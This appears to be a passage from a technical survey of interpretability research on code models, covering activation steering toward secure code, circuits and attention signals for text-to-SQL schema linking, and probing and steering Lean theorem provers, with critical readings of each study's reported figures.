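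The researchers also found that activations for insecure code form groups by type of flaw, such as unsafe use of `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. A simple classifier that sorted samples into four types had an F1 score of 0.72 at layer 14 and 0.41 at the first layer. The improvement suggests that the model combines information from several tokens, though a name such as `eval` by itself partly indicates the type of flaw.

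### Steering towards secure code

Adding the vector may make code safer, whatever the vector represents. Wendlinger and colleagues call this method SCS-Code. They add the vector at one layer, for every token in the prompt and the output, and use the vector from Python samples for all languages.

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a model can get a high security score without writing working code. When researchers put a comment about security in front of the prompt, 81.7% of the distinct, compilable programs from StarCoder2-7B passed the security checks, but only 19.6% of its outputs passed the functional tests, because the model often wrote only comments. The share of programs that are both secure and correct is therefore the most informative figure.

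The CodeGuard+ benchmark has 91 tasks with functional tests, and two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, check the code for flaws. The table shows the percentages without and with steering.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 80.3 → 84.4 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
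| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

The share of programs that were both correct and secure rose for all six models, though the increase for StarCoder2 was within the margin of error. Only CodeLlama showed a clear drop in working programs. When the researchers tripled the steering vector for Llama3.1-8B, more of the compilable programs passed the security checks, but fewer did what the task required.

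If the direction controls security, subtracting the vector should make code less secure. Subtracting it lowered the combined score from 44.2% to 37.1% for Mistral and from 52.8% to 47.3% for DeepSeek-Coder. For Llama3.1-8B and CodeLlama, the score rose by about a point, which is within the margin of error. The vector therefore controls security in both directions for some models but not all.

An older approach was still competitive with steering. It requires developers to list safe and unsafe code for each kind of task, then makes the model's output include the safe code and avoid the unsafe code. On CodeGuard+, it raised Llama3.1-8B's combined score to 59.2%, compared with 52.9% for steering, and using both gave 61.6%. On CWEval, a broader benchmark in five languages, steering scored slightly higher, at 16.8%, compared with 15.9% for the older approach and 13.6% for the unmodified model.

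Yu and colleagues steer more selectively. They have a separate correction for each category of flaw and apply it only when the probe for that category raises an alarm. The corrections also shrink as the output gets longer, because repeated additions would otherwise build up and disrupt the text. The simplest kind is the average activation for secure code minus the average for vulnerable code. Another follows the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest from vulnerable to secure, and a third uses a small network to predict the correction from the current activation. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the results in per cent were:

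| Correction | Programs where CodeQL found none of the main flaws | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| difference of averages | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| probe direction | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| probe direction, applied at every token | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| probe direction, without shrinking | 85.8 | 69.6 |
| small network | 85.7 | 81.2 |

Both safeguards helped preserve working code. The paper's headline gains, 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points on HumanEval (about three of 164 problems), come from different versions of the method.

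The two columns also cover different programs. CodeQL checked answers to security-related prompts, while the functional tests covered only HumanEval. The figures therefore can't show whether the more secure programs still performed the requested tasks, which the combined score on CodeGuard+ does measure.

Reversing the corrections was meant to weaken security, but with the 7B model, two of the four reversed versions raised the share of programs without flaws, to 78.9% and 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suggest that corrections for different flaws may cancel out when the software adds all of them at once, as it did here. Part of the benefit may also come from disturbing the model in almost any direction, as the random vectors did in the type experiment. Testing a random vector of the same length would help to decide between these explanations.

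### Steering compared with running an analyser

Both security studies use CodeQL to help decide which programs are secure. The gains therefore come largely from avoiding flaws that CodeQL can already detect. A developer could instead run CodeQL on the finished program and ask the model for another attempt. Steering might reduce the number of attempts, and adding a single vector at one layer takes almost no extra computation. But the probes used to determine when to apply a correction slow generation, because the current implementation runs all of them at every token.

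CWEval provides more independent evidence because it runs each program and checks whether an attack succeeds. SCS-Code raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure on CWEval by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points for all four models tested. About 80% of the steered models' programs were still incorrect, insecure or both.

An internal signal would be most valuable for flaws that tests and analysers miss. These studies do not show that it can find them, because their probes and vectors were built from labels for known kinds of flaw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose looking for undiscovered vulnerabilities as future work. A first step could be to leave a whole category of flaw out of the probes' training data and test whether they still detect it.

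The results may also not carry over to the much larger models that developers now use, since the models in these experiments have between 1 and 16 billion parameters. Wendlinger and colleagues expect their findings to generalise because other research has found similar concepts in models of different sizes. In the Qwen2.5-Coder experiments, the probes became more accurate as the models grew, but the best correction raised the security score by 8.9 points for the 7B model and by only 0.7 for the 14B model, whose score was already higher at 87.8%. One of the models that Silva and colleagues probed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is larger and newer, but their probes may have reflected test results that the agent had already read.

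## What changes when the output is a database query or a formal proof?

A database query is usually shorter than a function and uses a smaller grammar, but it has to fit both a question in English and a particular database. Suppose a database contains this table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE spaces (label TEXT, breadth REAL, depth REAL)
```

A user asks, "Which rooms are wider than three metres, widest first?" The right query is:

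```sql
SELECT label FROM spaces WHERE breadth > 3 ORDER BY breadth DESC
```

Writing the query takes two kinds of decision. The first is which skeleton to use, here `SELECT _ FROM _ WHERE _ > _ ORDER BY _ DESC`. "Wider than" calls for a condition, and "widest first" calls for a descending sort. The second is which tables and columns go in the blanks. Researchers call this *schema linking*, because it links words in the question to the database's *schema*, its list of tables and columns. Here "rooms" has to become `spaces` and "wider" has to become `breadth`. If the model writes `depth` instead, the query still parses and runs.

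Taniguchi, Nakayama and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance*, measured how much schema links matter. They labelled the links by hand for part of Spider, a benchmark of questions about 200 databases, and gave two older systems links of varying quality. Without links, one of the systems, IRNet, answered "How many countries exist?" by counting entries in a table of car makers. IRNet's queries matched the reference 49.0% of the time without links, 58.8% with links from its own rules and 62.5% with the hand-labelled links. Linking therefore matters a good deal, but more than a third of the queries still differed from the reference when every link was right.

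IRNet did its linking in a separate step that anyone could inspect. A language model makes both kinds of decision inside one network.

### Circuits for simple queries

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, built a set of artificial datasets for studying this. Each contains 100,000 examples, and the queries become harder in five levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | `SELECT` and `FROM` |
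| 2 | sorting with `ORDER BY` |
| 3 | functions such as `COUNT` and `MIN` |
| 4 | conditions with `WHERE` |
| 5 | a second table, with `JOIN` |

The researchers fine-tuned TinyStories-33M (which has only two layers), Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first datasets, the question used the same names as the schema. By changing names in one place at a time, the researchers found that TinyStories took the table name from the schema and the column names from the question, so it could copy the columns without linking the question to the schema. They therefore concentrated on versions in which the question often uses synonyms, such as "earnings" for `salary`. On level 3 with synonyms, the models produced an exact copy of the reference query 85.6%, 98.9% and 99.4% of the time, respectively.

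To find circuits, the researchers used *edge attribution patching*. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every connection it tests, whereas this method estimates the effect of all of them from gradients:

```
estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the score
```

If an activation rises from 2 to 5 and the score falls by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.3. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant, so it can be wrong for large changes in the activation.

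The search for a small set of components had four steps:

1. Corrupt one part of the prompt, such as the table name in the question, in 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs.
2. In each batch, keep the ten connections with the strongest effects.
3. Discard connections that do not recur in every batch (or in 80% of batches at level 3).
4. Collect the attention heads on the remaining connections, set the output of all other heads to zero, and measure how much accuracy survives.

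The last step tests the heads but not the connections between them, and it leaves the MLPs intact. The table compares the selected components with random sets of similar size.

| Model and training level | Test level | Components kept | Accuracy recovered | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, level 1 | 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| TinyStories, level 3 | 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
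| TinyStories, level 3 | 2 | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| TinyStories, level 3 | 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, level 1 | 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |

The method clearly finds heads that matter more than average. But the circuits described as minimal keep around half of the model, and a random half often does fairly well too. In the two larger models, keeping only the selected heads recovered 5–10% of accuracy, so the researchers kept every layer containing a selected head.

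For their second method, they trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, found the smallest set of features that roughly reproduced the model's output, and traced those features back to heads and neurons. If both methods find the real mechanism, they should select many of the same heads. The published lists allow a comparison for the first layer of TinyStories, which has 16 heads. The last column gives the overlap expected if both sets were random.

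| Training level → test level | Heads from patching | Heads from SAEs | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 3 → 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 → 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 3 → 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

The methods agree well on the simplest task but no better than chance on the hardest. Harrasse and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as consistently higher than for random circuits. For the last row they give a random overlap of 36%, which cannot be right, because two sets of ten heads out of 16 must share at least four, or 40%.

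The results also depend on how one removes a head. When the researchers replaced head outputs with their averages instead of zeros, a single head was enough to recover 99% of accuracy on level 2. Random circuits of the same size did about as well, so the researchers set these results aside. All the prompts follow one template, so an average activation may already contain most of what a head contributes. Zeros, like random noise in activation patching, can disrupt the model and make an irrelevant head look necessary.

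Finally, the researchers applied the logit lens to Qwen. SQL keywords became probable in early layers and table names only in deeper ones. They concluded that the model determines the query's intent first and then links it to the schema. That order is plausible, but this dataset is a weak test of it. Every answer begins with `SELECT`, followed by columns, `FROM` and a table, so the model can predict many keywords from this format alone. A better test would compare two questions whose queries have different structures, at the position where the queries diverge.

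### Corrupting an older text-to-SQL model

An earlier study, Shao and Nakashole's *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (2024), used realistic questions and a different kind of network, T5-large adapted to the Spider benchmark. T5 has an *encoder*, which turns the question and schema into one vector per token, and a *decoder*, which reads those vectors and writes the query. Using cases the intact model got right, the researchers set some of the encoder's final vectors to zero and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the right next token.

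| Vectors set to zero | Probability of the right column | Probability of the right keyword or operator |
|---|---|---|
| question | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| whole schema | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| right column only | 0.52 | – |
| rest of the schema | 0.98 | – |

The decoder mostly gets the query's skeleton from the question's vectors and each column name from that column's vector. But the column's vector must already contain information from the question, because the probability of the right column fell to 0.25 when the researchers zeroed the question before the encoder had processed it. In this model, much of the schema linking therefore happens before the decoder writes anything.

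The decoder can also make up for some missing links. The column probability stayed at 0.91 when the schema could not attend to the question in the encoder, and also when the decoder could not read the question. Blocking both routes lowered it to 0.64. Shao and Nakashole call this "duplicative robustness". The apparent robustness depends on the blocking method, however. These figures come from setting attention weights to zero. When the remaining weights were rescaled to add up to one, blocking the encoder route alone lowered the probability to 0.69.

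The oddest result came from stopping the decoder's upper layers from attending to what it had already written. The model then often replaced SQL with English:

| Expected | Written |
|---|---|
| `WHERE year < 1980` | `WHERE year prior 1980` |
| `ORDER BY title` | `arranged alphabetically` |
| `COUNT(DISTINCT governmentform)` | `COUNT(different governmentform)` |

The researchers take this as evidence that the model has aligned the meaning of SQL with that of English. But T5 was trained on English long before SQL, so it may default to English when it has not determined which language to write. Either way, it still encoded that a condition or a sort belonged there. The examples fit less well with another of the researchers' conclusions, that the upper layers concentrate on choosing tables and columns, because the output has the right columns but the wrong grammar.

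### Reading schema links from attention

Shao and Nakashole also found that attention patterns differed between columns the query needed and the other columns. In one head of the encoder's last layer, 73% of the attention from needed columns went to the question, compared with 6% for the others. A simple classifier using only such attention weights identified the needed columns with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the full model and 0.60 for exact name matching.

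Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnLink*, turned a similar pattern into a practical tool for newer models. The prompt contains the question, the schema and a list of candidate columns, and asks the model to copy one relevant column. The model never has to write the answer. The software reads how strongly one attention head attends from the last token of the prompt to each candidate:

```
score of a column = average attention from the last token to the column's tokens
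```

One version leaves the model unchanged and uses 400 labelled examples to choose the best head. Another trains the model so that a head in its last layer attends to the right columns. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100% if every needed column ranks above every unneeded one. BIRD and Spider2-SQLite are harder benchmarks than Spider.

| Method | Spider | BIRD | Spider2-SQLite |
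|---|---|---|---|
| separate ranking model (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 89.7% | 71.8% | 63.1% |
| attention in Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged | 92.3% | 79.8% | 67.8% |
| attention in Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The unchanged model's result is more interesting for interpretability. Nobody trained that head to rank columns, yet it beat a model built for ranking, and it was the best head on all three benchmarks. The trained version is a better tool, but it shows only that a head can learn to rank columns.

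Neither version shows that the model uses this head when it writes SQL. The researchers read the head's attention under a prompt that asks for copying, and they did not disable the head to see whether queries got worse. They call the attention an "operational rather than causal signal". One could test for a causal role by blocking the head's attention to `breadth` while the model writes the query about rooms, and checking whether the model chooses another column.

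### When two queries return the same rows

Experiments like these require a way to tell which queries are right. A common check is to run the model's query and the reference query on a database and compare the rows they return. As with programs, one difference proves that the queries aren't equivalent, but matching rows show only that they agree on that database.

Suppose `spaces` contains rooms that are 2, 4 and 5 metres wide. The conditions `breadth > 3` and `breadth >= 4` return the same two rooms, but only the first would return a room 3.5 metres wide. The check can also miss linking errors. If those two rooms are also the only ones more than 3 metres deep, `depth > 3` returns the correct rooms even though it uses the wrong column. A researcher comparing activations for right and wrong queries would then put a query with a linking error in the "right" group. Running both queries on several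 databases with different contents makes the check less likely to miss such differences.

Comparing the text of the queries has the opposite weakness, since it can reject a query that is equivalent to the reference. One reference query in TinySQL selects `MIN(code)` and then sorts the result by `code`. The minimum is a single row, so the sort does nothing, but a model that left it out would be marked wrong. For schema linking, it is safer to extract the tables and columns from the reference query and compare those directly, as Song and colleagues did.

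SQL has received most of the attention, and there seems to be very little interpretability work on other logical forms, such as "the set of x such that room(x) and width(x) > 3". In systems like Logic-LM, models write such forms, but the evaluations cover only the answers, not the activations. The two decisions would be similar, with predicates such as `width` replacing columns, so most of the methods above should carry over, though nobody knows yet whether the findings do.

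### Proof states as labels

A proof gives researchers more to work with, because a proof assistant reports what has changed after every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, each step is a *tactic*, an instruction that changes the *proof state*. The state lists the known facts and the goals that remain. Here is a proof about the formula in `area`:

```lean
theorem area_eq (w h : Nat) : w * (h + 1) = w * h + w := by
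  rw [Nat.mul_add]
  rw [Nat.mul_one]
```

| After | Remaining goal |
|---|---|
| start | w * (h + 1) = w * h + w |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | w * h + w * 1 = w * h + w |
| `rw [Nat.mul_one]` | none |

The first tactic multiplies out the bracket and the second replaces `w * 1` with `w`. Both sides are then identical, and Lean closes the goal. A state can also contain several open goals (*ProofBridge*, 2025). Lean turns the tactics into a single expression called a proof term, and a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model reads a state, writes a tactic and finds out from the checker whether the proof has advanced.

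Lean also records which tactics fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these records as rewards in training. It counts every tactic before the first error as sound and everything from that error onwards as failed. A sound tactic follows the rules but may not advance the proof, so soundness and progress are separate labels. A probe could be trained to predict either label, or the remaining goal.

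No published study appears to have probed a theorem-proving model for these labels. The closest work builds separate predictors. For example, *LeanProgress* (2025) fine-tunes DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to estimate the number of remaining steps from the text of a proof state. This shows that the text contains clues about progress, but not that a prover's activations track that progress.

The choice of model would matter for such a probe. Many provers receive the current state in the prompt before each tactic, so a probe that recovered the goal might only be recovering text from the prompt. Other models write the whole proof at once and are never given the intermediate goal `w * h + w * 1 = w * h + w`, just as a model that writes `area` is never given the result of `h + 1`. Finding that goal in their activations would be much more informative, though one would still need to check that the probe had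 not computed it from the tactics. Proofs with tactics that run long automatic searches would make a good test, because a small probe could hardly imitate those searches.

### Steering a theorem prover

Researchers have intervened on provers, however. *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025) used average differences between activations, much as the study of type annotations did. Its data came from *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model to write an informal thought before each tactic and raised its solve rate from 43.4% to 46.3%. Kirtania and Iyer wanted a similar benefit without training. They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same proof step with and without an informal explanation, and took the average difference in activations at the last token.

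They steered late layers where the explanation greatly changed the activations, such as layers 22 and 25 of InternLM2-7B. The main benchmark was miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems already stated in Lean.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The first two gains amount to about four and nine problems. The third is far larger but less certain. The researchers give StepProver's total without steering as 117 proofs in one place, but their breakdown by length adds up to 128, so the gain is either 45 or 34 proofs. The gain also depends on how the software searches for proofs. With another search method, the steered model solved at most 51.6%, while Kim and Yun list the unsteered model at 58.5% with twice that search budget. On PutnamBench, a much harder set of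 657 problems, steering raised StepProver's total from six to seven and left InternLM2-7B at four.

Most of the new proofs were short. Steering raised the number of proofs with fewer than five steps from 76 to 94, but the number with more than 30 steps stayed at 11.

Kirtania and Iyer also compared steering with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. On InternLM2-7B, the larger of two LoRA versions did better than steering and the smaller did worse. Elsewhere in the paper they say steering gave better results than LoRA, but their experiment supports this only for the smaller version. Computing the steering vectors took about one hour on one graphics processor, a sixtieth of the time for LoRA.

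The vector's effect inside the model is less clear. Steered models write English comments between the tactics, such as "Apply same reasoning for y using identical polynomial structure". Lean ignores comments, so they cannot make a proof valid. But they are part of the model's input when it generates the next tactic, and they may help as a chain of thought does. In that case, the vector mainly works by making the model write comments, and an instruction in the prompt to write them might work as well.

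The researchers argue that steering affects more than the comments, because some comments were wrong and the proofs still passed. In one problem about complex numbers, a comment described a premature simplification, but Lean accepted the proof. This is weak evidence, since a comment can contain a mistake and still suggest a useful next step. A direct test would steer the model while preventing it from writing the symbol that begins a comment. The extra proofs would disappear if they depended on the comments, and remain if the vector changes how the model chooses tactics.

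The vector may not be specific to Lean. StepProver proved one of 412 problems in Rocq, another proof assistant, with the vector and none without it. One problem is too little evidence for the universal reasoning strategies the researchers suggest, and asking for comments could help in any formal language even without such strategies.

Steering also produced new failures, but they matter less here than they did for security or types, because a prover can try each problem with and without the vector and keep any proof the kernel accepts. The only drawback is the extra computation.

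### A valid proof of the wrong statement

That safeguard works only if the theorem matches what the user meant. In miniF2F, people wrote the statements. Other systems, including *ProofBridge*, have the model translate both the statement and the proof from English, and the kernel doesn't check the translation against the English.

An added assumption can make a theorem true for no useful reason:

```lean
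theorem empty_claim (w h : Nat) (hw : w < 0) : w * (h + 1) = w * h := by
  exact absurd hw (Nat.not_lt_zero w)
```

The conclusion is wrong for any real rectangle, but Lean accepts the proof because `Nat` contains only the whole numbers from 0 upwards. No width satisfies `w < 0`, and anything follows from an assumption that can never hold. Less obvious mistakes come from definitions. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for `Nat`, so a statement about differences can change meaning if the translator wrongly chooses `Nat` over `Int`, which includes negative numbers.

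Choosing between `Nat` and `Int` for "number" is much like choosing between `breadth` and `depth` for "wider". Both options pass the formal checks, and the right one depends on what the user meant. A study of how models translate theorems would therefore need labels from people who have compared the Lean statement with the original. Some partial checks take little effort, such as trying to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, which would have revealed the flaw in the theorem above.
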